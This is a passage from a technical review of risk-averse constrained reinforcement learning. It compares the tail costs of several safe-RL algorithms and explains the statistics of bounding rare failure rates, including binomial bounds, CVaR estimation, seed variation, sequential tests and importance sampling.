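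Yang and colleagues calculated CVaR from all 300 episodes together, so the worst episodes could all have come from a single bad training run. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of constraining the tail. At α = 0.9, WCSAC is almost risk-neutral and should behave much like SAC-Lagrangian, yet its tail cost was 31.4. The different cost model, or luck with three seeds, may explain part of the improvement.

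*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger test, with ten seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. It introduces ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), which constrains CVaR as WCSAC does but also explores actions whose reward might be higher, or cost lower, than its networks currently predict. This exploration is meant to keep a risk-averse algorithm from settling on a policy that does little.

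A continuous-movement version of Greenberg and colleagues' guarded maze shows why exploration matters. The short route has a cost of 2 normally and 20 if a guard is present, while the long route always has a cost of 4. A guard is present in 15% of episodes, so the short route's average cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, just within the budget of 5, but its average cost over the worst 5% of episodes is 20. SAC-Lagrangian learned the short route with every seed, while ORAC learned the long route with every seed and WCSAC learned it with 60% of seeds. According to the paper, WCSAC can get stuck on a policy that takes neither route.

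The paper also uses two modified Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 400-step episodes and a cost budget of 10. On PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean return of 35.1 and a mean cost of 15.5, but its worst quarter of episodes had an average cost of 31.0. ORAC, which is trained to limit cost in the worst quarter, had a worst-quarter average of 10.0 and a mean return of 32.8. On PointButton1, where some obstacles move, ORAC's worst-quarter average was 12.7, slightly over budget, compared with 36.1 for SAC-Lagrangian. Its mean return was also lower, at 11.2 compared with 14.6.

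### Tail costs of five standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measure a smaller tail in their October preprint, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, using one protocol for every policy. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR of cost at 0.1 does not exceed the budget of 25. To estimate this, they trained each policy for a million steps, ran it for 100 episodes using its average action, and averaged the ten highest costs. They tested CPO; SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, which apply the multiplier to three common training algorithms; and FOCOPS, which also limits the size of each policy update.

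| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR / budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
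| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

No algorithm was tail-safe on any of the three tasks. Only CPO on PointGoal1 was safe on average but unsafe in the tail, because every other row was over budget on average too. Mean cost alone would have revealed those other failures, but not their size. CPO's return was very low, so the table has no example of a policy that was good at its task and safe on average but unsafe in the tail.

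Tetteh and Fleming's high-return policies may not represent what their algorithms can do. In Ji and colleagues' results for PointGoal1, unconstrained PPO had a return of 26.3 and a mean cost of 48.2, almost the same as Tetteh and Fleming's TRPO-Lagrangian. Ji and colleagues' own TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 19.0 and a mean cost of 22.9, which is within budget, and their CPO had a return of 20.5 and a mean cost of 27.4. The two sets of results may differ because of the software, the settings or the length of training, but the difference suggests the constraint had little effect on several of Tetteh and Fleming's policies.

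### Stricter constraints in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming next asked whether stricter training could bring the tail within budget without losing the return. They tried four kinds of constraint:

- A network predicts whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the policy pursues reward only in states that the network considers safe, and otherwise reduces the predicted violation.
- The policy observes the share of the budget that remains, z, which starts at 1 and falls by c/d after a step with cost c. Once z is negative, a penalty replaces the reward.
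- The multiplier responds to the tail of the ten latest training episodes instead of the mean. In one version it responds to their CVaR at 0.1, which for ten episodes is just the single highest cost.
- A critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and training penalizes the average of the highest ones.

The study included 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, each with a single seed. Seventeen policies on PointGoal1, including one trained without a constraint, also had results from the standard test. None was tail-safe. As the constraints became stricter, return approached zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, runs with both kinds of constraint tested had returns near zero and tail costs of 200 to 420.

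This is strong evidence that these implementations failed, but weaker evidence that the task forces a choice between return and a safe tail. The policies that lost their return didn't gain safety in exchange, since SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian had lower cost tails and returns above 25. If the robot starts outside the hazards on PointGoal1, standing still would keep the tail safe, so training found neither this trivial safe policy nor a good one.

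ORAC's results support the same conclusion. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most 2.5 times that of the worst quarter, so ORAC's CVaR at 0.1 on its version of PointGoal1 was at most 25, or 2.5 times its budget. All of Tetteh and Fleming's policies on that task had a CVaR at 0.1 more than four times their budget, but the ORAC policies had five times as much training and shorter episodes. The method of estimating CVaR also mattered. In a comparison with five seeds on PointGoal1, a version of WCSAC with a quantile critic had an average cost of 14.3 over its worst half of episodes. A version that rewrote CVaR in a form that was easier to optimize averaged 9.0, within the budget of 10.

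### Safe tails in locomotion

The results were much better on the velocity tasks. Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC into OQ-SAC, which keeps the optimistic exploration and the penalty on predicted tail cost but uses a fixed multiplier for each task. They tested three seeds per algorithm, except for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, where they tested five.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian CVaR |
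|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on three tasks and with four of five seeds on Walker2d, where the remaining policy had a tail cost of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe with every seed on Ant and Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian's tail costs on Hopper and Ant were within budget when averaged over seeds, but at least one policy on each task was over budget. Averaging tail costs over seeds can therefore hide a bad training run, just as averaging costs over episodes can hide a bad episode.

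Penalizing or limiting only the mean cost during training was enough to make these policies tail-safe. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced OQ-SAC's tail penalty with a penalty on mean predicted cost, it remained tail-safe with every seed on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper, its reward was also higher than the full version's (1,246 versus 877). In a test with one seed, training SAC-Lagrangian with mean-cost budgets of 10 and 5 instead of 25 produced tail-safe policies on both tasks, although the best one on HalfCheetah had a reward of only 1,693.

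If the mean cost is at most αd, or 2.5 in these tests, CVaR cannot exceed d. Keeping the mean that low is practical when the body can run just below the speed limit throughout the episode. With deterministic transitions and similar starting states, a policy that stays below the speed limit in one episode will usually do so in the next, whereas a navigating robot has to find a new safe route each time.

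A policy can be safe even in its worst episodes and still perform its task poorly. Tetteh and Fleming's version of WCSAC had a tail cost of only 4.5 on Ant, but its mean return was −683.

### Ways to state the gap

The simplest measure of the gap is the mean minus CVaR for returns, and CVaR minus the mean for costs. Tetteh and Fleming instead divide the tail cost by the mean cost, and also by the budget. Five of their results show how much the choice of measure matters.

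| Policy | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | Difference | Tail / mean | Tail / budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, HalfCheetah | 548 | 581 | 33 | 1.1 | 23.2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, HalfCheetah | 308 | 597 | 289 | 1.9 | 23.9 |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 19 | 139 | 120 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointPush1 | 8 | 76 | 68 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| OQ-SAC, Hopper | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.04 |

The difference has the same units as the cost, so a reader can interpret it directly, but it can't be compared across tasks with different cost scales. It is also small for PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah because the average episode already had a very high cost.

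The ratio measures how concentrated the cost is. Multiplying it by α gives the share of total cost that falls in the worst fraction α of episodes, which is about 73% for CPO on PointGoal1. But the ratio is unstable when the mean is close to zero. OQ-SAC on Hopper has the highest ratio in the table even though its worst tenth of episodes averaged a cost of only 1, and on HalfCheetah its ratio is undefined because both figures are zero. For non-negative costs, the ratio can't exceed 1/α. Tetteh and Fleming report a highest value of 10.2, for OQ-SAC on PointPush1, which is above the limit of 10 at α = 0.1, presumably because the mean cost was rounded down to 20.

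Ratios work even less well for returns, because their zero point is arbitrary. The invented policy A has a mean return of 90 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 0, so its ratio of CVaR to mean is 0. Adding 100 points to every episode's return changes the ratio to 100/190, or about 0.53, although the policy behaves the same. The difference between the mean and the CVaR is 90 in both cases.

Dividing the tail by the budget shows whether the worst episodes are acceptable, but the answer depends on who set the budget and why. The ratio also leaves out the mean, so it can't identify a policy that is safe only on average.

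Plotting return against tail cost keeps a policy that does little from looking like a success. Tetteh and Fleming plotted seven multiplier settings for HalfCheetah, and several were tail-safe with returns near 2,900. Their PointGoal1 plot had no points in the safe region. An empty region shows only that the tested methods didn't reach it, while in a crowded plot the best of many noisy points may look good only by luck. The points are also averages, which don't show whether the costly episodes were the ones with high returns. A robot that cuts through hazards may get its best return and its highest cost in the same episode, so a tester should also plot individual episodes.

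### When can training control the tail?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that training can control the tail of the cost distribution when policies reliably produce safe, high-return episodes. In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every HalfCheetah episode and in 99.5% of Walker2d episodes. Median returns in those safe episodes were above 2,900. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

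Part of this association follows from the definition. If the ten highest costs out of 100 average no more than 25, the lowest of those ten must be 25 or less, so at least 91 episodes were within budget. A tail-safe policy with a good return will therefore always have many safe episodes with good returns. To predict which tasks are controllable, a tester would have to measure safe episodes before strict training and then see whether that training succeeds.

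Frequent safe episodes are not enough either. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 while keeping the training seed and the multiplier fixed.

| Hazards | Mean return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, only six episodes were over budget, but their cost must have averaged at least 177 to produce a tail cost of 116.2. The robot also made no progress towards its goals. It apparently did little and sometimes spent a long time in a hazard. The policy trained with one hazard is more promising, because it earned a high return, was safe in 90% of episodes, and exceeded the tail-safety limit by only 16 points. Trying larger multipliers with one hazard would test the proposed explanation better than comparing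 navigation and locomotion again.

That comparison can't separate the effect of how costs arise from the effects of other differences between the tasks. The tail was controlled in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, and the two groups also differ in their randomness, sensors and rewards. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge this, along with the small number of seeds and the wide margin of error in tail estimates based on ten episodes each. They also tested under nominal conditions, so their results can't show whether the safe locomotion policies would remain safe on a slippery floor.

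Earlier results suggest that the type of task doesn't determine whether a policy's worst episodes can be kept within budget. Yang and colleagues brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget on a navigation task with a fixed layout, but lost some return. ORAC brought the worst quarter to its limit with changing layouts, and its return was about 7% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's.

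## How many test episodes are needed?

Tetteh and Fleming calculate each tail cost they report for a policy by averaging the ten worst of 100 episodes. Whether 100 episodes are enough depends on how rare the harm is and what the test is meant to establish. One episode is enough to show that policy A enters the hazard region, but measuring how often A incurs the penalty takes thousands.

### When no failure occurs

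Let p be the probability that an episode contains a failure, such as a penalty. If episodes are independent, the probability that n episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. For policy A, with p = 0.02, this is 0.67 for 20 episodes and 0.13 for 100. A tester who runs 20 episodes will usually see no failures.

A clean record still rules out high failure rates, because they would make it unlikely. The largest rate that gives a clean record at least a 5% chance solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound is

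p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p_max is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean episodes, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. After 20, the exact bound is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%. To exclude a rate of 2% or more, a tester needs at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3 clean episodes, which rounds up to 149.

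The 95% describes the method, not this particular policy. If the true rate is 2.95% or higher, the chance of a clean record from 100 episodes is at most 5%. The probability that this policy's rate is below 2.95% also depends on what the tester knew before the test.

The calculation requires independent episodes from the conditions the claim covers. Tetteh and Fleming reset test episode i with random seed 1000 + i and use deterministic actions, so running their protocol twice on the same policy should reproduce the same 100 episodes. The two runs together would still count as 100 episodes. Counting time steps instead of episodes doesn't tighten the bound. A hundred clean episodes of 1,000 steps contain 100,000 clean steps, which puts an upper bound of about 0.003% on the failure rate per step, but over 1,000 steps that adds up to about 3% per episode, as before.

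### When some failures occur

The same reasoning works for any number of failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, state the general bound as the largest rate at which k or fewer failures in n episodes would still have probability β:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = β

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of n. With β = 0.05, the upper bound after 100 episodes is 2.95% for no failures, 4.7% for one and 6.2% for two. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For two failures in 100 episodes, it runs from 0.24% to 7.0%, a 29-fold range.

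A common shortcut estimates the margin of error on an observed rate as ±1/√n, where n is the number of episodes. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule for observed rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials. With 100 episodes, the margin is 10 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a failure rate near 2%.

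For rare events the relative error is usually more informative. The standard error of an observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a relative standard error of r requires

n = (1 − p) / (p r²)

At p = 0.02, estimating the failure rate with a relative standard error of 50% takes 196 episodes, and reducing the error to 10% takes 4,900. Getting an estimate within 10% of the true rate in 95% of tests takes about 18,800. Precision depends mainly on the number of failures seen. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100,000 episodes if the true rate is one in a thousand.

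### How far an estimated CVaR can be off

With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, the estimated CVaR is the average of the ten lowest returns. If policy A incurs the penalty in k ≤ 10 episodes, the estimate is 100 − 50k, while the true CVaR is 0.

| Penalties in 100 episodes | Probability | Estimated CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | −50 |
| 4 or more | 0.14 | −100 or lower |

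The CVaR estimate has a standard error of 70 points, compared with 7 for the mean return from the same 100 episodes, because each penalty lowers the mean by 5 points and the CVaR by 50. Estimating this CVaR as precisely as the mean would therefore take 100 times as many episodes. The difference is much smaller when a policy's returns are roughly normally distributed, as they are after many steps in a noisy zone. In that case, the standard error of CVaR at 0.1 is about 1.9 times that of the mean, so 3.7 times as many episodes are enough.

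The estimator is also biased upwards, because having fewer penalties than tail episodes raises the estimate, while having more can't lower it. At α = 0.02, policy A's true CVaR is −400, and the estimate from 100 episodes is the average of the two lowest returns. This estimate is 100 with no penalties, −150 with one and −400 with two or more, so its expected value is about −266. At α = 0.1 the bias almost disappears, because more than ten penalties in 100 episodes are very unlikely.

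An estimator can have a small bias and still be inaccurate in a typical test. With 20 episodes and α = 0.1, the average estimate for policy A is about 2, close to the true value of 0. But two testers in three see no penalty and report 100, while the rest report −150 or −400.

### Why the bootstrap misses what the sample missed

The bootstrap is a common way to compute a confidence interval for a statistic whose error has no simple formula. The tester draws n returns at random, with replacement, from the n observed ones, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

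If a test of policy A contains no penalty, neither does any resample. Every recalculated CVaR is 100, so the interval has zero width and excludes the true value of 0. This happens in 13% of tests with 100 episodes, so an interval labelled 95% misses the true value at least that often. If the test contains one penalty, some resamples contain none and others two or three, so the interval runs from −50 to 100.

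The bootstrap works better for ordinary variation, which a sample does represent. In one comparison of two algorithms in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the bootstrap needed only 30 training runs to detect a difference, while a Bernstein interval, which allows for values that the sample missed, needed as many as 1,000. The paper also warns against concluding from a few runs that variance is low, and a bootstrap makes this mistake when the rare event is absent from the sample.

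### Bounds that allow for unseen episodes

A guaranteed bound has to allow for episodes worse than any in the sample, so it needs an assumption about how bad an episode can be. *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007) proved that, for bounded outcomes, the probability of an error of a given size in the usual CVaR estimate falls exponentially as the sample grows.

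Thomas and Learned-Miller published an alternative in 2019. It rests on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the share of observed returns below any value can differ from the true share. With confidence 1 − δ, for δ up to 0.5, the true share exceeds the observed one by no more than

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

at every value simultaneously. The tester takes a share ε of episodes from the top of the observed distribution, moves it to the worst possible return, and calculates the CVaR of the result.

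With 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.122. This is larger than the 0.1 tail, so the bound on policy A's CVaR at 0.1 is −400, the worst possible return, regardless of the test results. This method requires at least 150 episodes to give a better bound. With 1,000 episodes, ε is 0.039. If 20 of them contain a penalty, the pessimistic estimate of the share of episodes with penalties is 5.87%, and the bound is 100 − 500 × 0.0587/0.1, or about −194.

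That calculation assumes that no return can be lower than −400. If the tester can't rule out a return of −1,000, the bound from the same 1,000 episodes falls to about −426. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects the original paper's claim that its upper bound on the CVaR of a loss did not depend on the largest possible loss. The bound requires a limit on how bad outcomes can be, but not on how good.

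Thomas also compares the two methods. As the tail gets smaller, the width of Brown's interval grows with 1/√α and that of the 2019 interval with 1/α, so Brown's has the better dependence on α. But Brown's requires upper and lower limits on the return and a continuous distribution, and policy A's return isn't continuous because it takes only two values. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) similarly calls the 2019 bounds very sharp in practice but sub-optimal in α. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still describes them as the state of the art and derives them as a special case of a more general result. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes the same special case in a form that is easier to interpret.

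Other bounds replace the worst possible outcome with an assumption about how quickly extreme outcomes become unlikely. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives a one-sided bound for unbounded outcomes with light tails. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) extends this to heavy tails by truncating extreme values in the estimator and assuming a limit on one of the distribution's moments. If no rare accident occurs during testing, the results can't be used to check these assumptions or a worst return.

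Knowing the possible returns tightens the bound on CVaR more than using a better general inequality does. If every episode of policy A earns either 100 or −400, and p is the probability of −400, then CVaR at 0.1 is 100 − 5,000p for any p up to 0.1, so an exact bound on p gives a bound on CVaR. After 20 penalties in 1,000 episodes, p is at most 2.9% and CVaR is at least about −45, compared with −194 from the general method. After 100 episodes with no penalties, CVaR is at least −48.

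The same shortcut applies to costs. Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC policies for the cheetah had a tail cost of zero with every seed. An episode in that task can cost at most 1,000. After 100 cost-free episodes, up to 2.95% of episodes could still be costly. If all of those reached the maximum, the mean cost would be 29.5 and the worst tenth would average 295, both above the budget of 25. It would take 1,197 cost-free episodes to bring the bound on the worst tenth below the budget. The cheetah's episodes are so alike that one of maximum cost is very unlikely after 100 cost-free ones. That is a good reason to trust the policy, but it depends on knowing how the simulator works rather than on the number of episodes.

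For graded outcomes on a known scale, Dietrich and colleagues give the empirical Bernstein bound on a mean, which uses the variance observed in the sample. When all outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

√(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

with confidence 1 − β, where V is the sample variance. After 100 clean episodes V is zero, but the second term still leaves a bound of 8.7%. The exact binomial bound of 2.95% is therefore much better for simple yes-or-no failures.

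### Variation between episodes and between training seeds

All these bounds concern one fixed policy. A claim about a training algorithm must also account for differences between the policies it produces from different random seeds. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) define a separate measure for each case. Their "risk across runs" is the CVaR of final performance over many training runs, and their "risk across rollouts" is the CVaR of performance over repeated episodes of one fixed policy.

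One study trained five algorithms on MuJoCo tasks, with 30 runs of each algorithm per task, and then ran each final policy for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3, another widely used algorithm, had the best median performance during training, but both ranked relatively poorly for the reliability of their final policies. Most of the studies of risky regions used far fewer runs. However, 30 episodes are few for testing an individual policy, because one that never failed in them could still have a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

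Pooling episodes from different seeds hides which policies the failures came from. Suppose an algorithm produces ten policies. In one case, each incurs a 500-point penalty in 2% of episodes, like policy A. In another, nine never incur it and the tenth incurs it in 20% of episodes. Both sets have a pooled penalty rate of 2% and a pooled CVaR at 0.1 of 0. Averaging the policies' separate CVaRs gives 0 for the uniform set and 50 for the uneven one, because nine policies score 100 and one scores −400. Only the ten separate values show that one policy is much worse than the rest.

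Pooling also makes the result look more precise than it is. If a tester runs each policy for 100 episodes and treats them as 1,000 independent trials, the standard error of the 2% rate is 0.44 percentage points. But if one in ten of the algorithm's training runs produces such a bad policy, a new set of ten might contain none or two, and the true standard error is about 1.9 points. Running more episodes of each policy would make the estimate for that policy more precise but would hardly reduce this error, so the tester has to train more policies to support a claim about the algorithm.

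The formula for clean records also applies to seeds. If all three training runs produce safe policies, up to 63% of future runs could still produce unsafe ones, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 45% with five safe runs, 26% with ten and just under 10% with 30. Tetteh and Fleming found one unsafe policy in five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d, which gives an upper bound of 66%, only slightly higher than the bound for three safe runs. This bound assumes that 100 episodes were enough to classify each policy correctly.

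Published standard deviations also need careful reading. For SAC-Lagrangian on the cheetah, Tetteh and Fleming report a tail cost of 597 with a standard deviation of 425 over three seeds. They divide by the number of seeds, but dividing by one fewer, as the usual sample estimate does, would raise the standard deviation to about 520. A conventional 95% interval for the average over all possible training runs would then be 597 ± 1,290. This interval includes negative costs, which are impossible, so three runs give only a very imprecise estimate of that average.

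*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examines the same problem for ordinary scores by drawing many small sets of runs from a collection of 100. The median score was still substantially uncertain with 50 runs, and published medians based on 5 to 20 runs were sometimes far too high or too low. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, had much narrower uncertainty intervals. However, it is a poor measure of rare harm because it discards the worst quarter of the scores, which would include the only dangerous policy in the uneven set of ten.

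### Choosing a checkpoint and reporting it on the same episodes

Training usually saves many versions of a policy, called checkpoints. A tester who picks the checkpoint with the best result and reports that result will overstate the checkpoint's safety, because the best result is partly luck.

Suppose ten checkpoints all behave exactly like policy A, and the tester runs each for 100 independent episodes. Each checkpoint has a 13% chance of finishing with no failures, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.867^10, or 76%. If the tester picks such a checkpoint and claims a failure rate below 2.95%, the claim is correct, because the true rate is 2%, but the reported CVaR is 100 instead of 0. With only 20 episodes per checkpoint, at least one checkpoint will almost certainly have no failures. If all ten checkpoints failed in 3% of episodes, the 2.95% limit would be false, and the tester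 would still have a 39% chance of finding a checkpoint with no failures in 100 episodes.

The simplest correction is to run the chosen checkpoint on new episodes and report only those, as Armengol Urpí and colleagues did. If running new episodes is impractical, the tester can divide the allowed error by the number of candidates. For ten checkpoints, this lowers the allowed error from 0.05 to 0.005 and raises the bound after 100 clean episodes from 2.95% to 5.2%. Deciding in advance to report the last checkpoint, as Chan and colleagues did, avoids this selection, but it may not be the best checkpoint.

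Choosing settings causes the same bias. Tetteh and Fleming tried three cost budgets for the same algorithm and reported the highest-return policy that passed the 100-episode safety test. With only three candidates the bias is modest, but a policy close to the limit could have passed by luck. If researchers also consult a fixed list of test seeds while tuning, they may settle on settings that suit those 100 layouts, so the final test needs layouts that nobody has used before.

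### Comparing two policies on the same seeds

Some layouts and starting states are harder than others. Running two policies on the same list of seeds keeps this variation from favouring either one. The tester then analyses the difference within each pair of episodes instead of comparing two separate averages.

In an invented example, policy E fails in 16 of 400 episodes and policy F fails in 8. With separate seeds, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 1.2 points. If the policies instead share seeds, and F fails only on layouts where E also fails, then only E fails on eight layouts and only F fails on none. The standard error falls to 0.7 points, and matching that with separate seeds would take three times as many episodes. If the policies were equally safe, E and F would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each of those eight layouts, and the chance that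 it was E every time would be 1 in 256.

Pairing helps only if the policies tend to score low in the same episodes. Policy B always scores 85, so comparing A and B on shared seeds doesn't help. Their true means differ by 5 points, and with 100 episodes the standard error of the difference is 7. Reducing the standard error to 2.5, half the true difference, takes 784 episodes. A shared seed may also stop producing the same disturbances once the policies act differently, because an extra random draw in one episode shifts all the later ones. Using separate random number generators for the layout, the disturbances and the action noise reduces this problem.

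For CVaR, the worst tenth of episodes may fall on different seeds for the two policies, so the tester can't calculate the difference in CVaR by averaging the paired differences. The tester can instead resample whole pairs, recalculate both CVaRs each time and form an interval for their difference. This bootstrap can't include accidents that neither policy had during testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also recommends an interval for the difference when the separate intervals overlap, because overlap alone doesn't show that two algorithms perform equally well.

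Comparing algorithms requires resampling training runs instead of episodes. Chan and colleagues use a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the runs of two algorithms into new groups and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Three runs per algorithm can be grouped in only 20 ways, so a one-sided test can't give a p-value below 5%, even if every run of one algorithm beat every run of the other. Five runs per algorithm can be grouped in 252 ways, which lowers the minimum to about 0.4%. Chan and colleagues also correct for the number of comparisons, since a study that compares many pairs will find some differences by chance.

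### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A fixed number of episodes can be more than needed when one policy is clearly worse and too few when two policies are close. But adding episodes until a result looks convincing increases the risk of a false conclusion. If a tester repeats a 100-episode test of policy A on new seeds and keeps only the first clean batch, the chance of finding one within five attempts is 51%, so the report has to include every batch.

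Snyder and colleagues show the same effect for comparisons of two success rates. Applying Barnard's test, a standard method for a fixed number of trials, repeatedly as results arrived produced too many false positives. Their method, STEP, lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester first chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false conclusion, such as 5%. Before testing begins, a program calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping after one trial of each policy, after two, and so on. It makes these stopping regions as large as possible while spreading the 5% evenly over all the permitted trials. The 5% limit must hold for any success rate that two equally good policies might share.

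In one experiment with a real robot folding a towel, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each. When two other policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, it reached no decision, which doesn't mean that the policies are equally good. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if 68% and 76% were the true rates, the tester would have to allow up to 500 trials.

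The result closest to rare harm comes from a simulated cube-stacking task, where one policy never succeeded in 500 trials and another succeeded in 3% of them. The statistics are the same if success and failure are swapped, so this resembles comparing a policy that never crashes with one that crashes in 3% of episodes. With a false-positive limit of 1%, STEP needed 225 trials of each policy, compared with 329 and 417 for two earlier sequential methods. These numbers come from one recorded sequence of trials and would have been different for another. STEP also handles only yes-or-no outcomes, so a tester could use it to compare how often policies exceed the cost budget, but not by how much.

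A simpler sequential plan for a single policy is to stop at the first failure and pass the policy only if it completes 149 episodes without one. Checking results as they arrive does not change the chance of passing, because there is only one way to pass. A policy with a 2% failure rate passes about 5% of the time, and its test ends after about 48 episodes on average. However, a policy that fails in only 0.5% of episodes still has a 53% chance of being rejected.

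### The rarest event that a clean test can exclude

The table gives 95% upper bounds on the failure rate of one frozen policy under nominal conditions, with independent episodes and no selection. For example, after 100 episodes without a failure, the tester can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 33 or higher, but not 1 in 34 or lower. The running times assume a single body running in real time, with 50 seconds per episode as in the standard cheetah task. Parallel simulation and methods that deliberately make failures more common both shorten these times.

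| Episodes | Bound after no failures | Most frequent failure not excluded | Bound after one failure | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1 in 4 | 39.4% | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1 in 8 | 21.6% | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 in 11 | 14.9% | 25 minutes |
| 100 | 2.95% | 1 in 34 | 4.7% | 83 minutes |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1 in 101 | 1.6% | 4.2 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1 in 335 | 0.47% | 14 hours |
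| 10,000 | 0.030% | 1 in 3,340 | 0.047% | 5.8 days |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 1 in 33,400 | 0.0047% | 58 days |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 1 in 334,000 | 0.00047% | 1.6 years |

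## How can failures too rare to meet by chance be found and counted?

A robot that runs 50-second episodes around the clock needs 58 days without a failure to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to about 1 in 33,000. Random testing takes this long because almost all episodes are easy. In a simulator, the tester can concentrate on hard starting states and disturbances, either to find a failure or to estimate how often failures occur.

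Finding one failure is easier than estimating how often failures occur. Suppose a robot falls 90% of the time from one unusual starting pose, which comes up once in a million episodes. A tester who knows the pose will probably see a fall on the first attempt. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that the quickest way to find a failure is to keep repeating the most dangerous start. But this pose adds only 0.9 falls per million episodes to the robot's failure rate, and repeating it gives no information about falls from other poses. To estimate the rate, the tester has to sample every kind of failure and correct for having made some of them more common than they are in normal use.

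### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the nominal probability of a scenario x, meaning a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. Let c(x) be 1 if the policy fails in that scenario and 0 otherwise. The failure rate p is the sum of P(x)c(x) over all scenarios. If the tester draws scenarios from another distribution Q, called the proposal, multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

p = Σ P(x) c(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × c(x)

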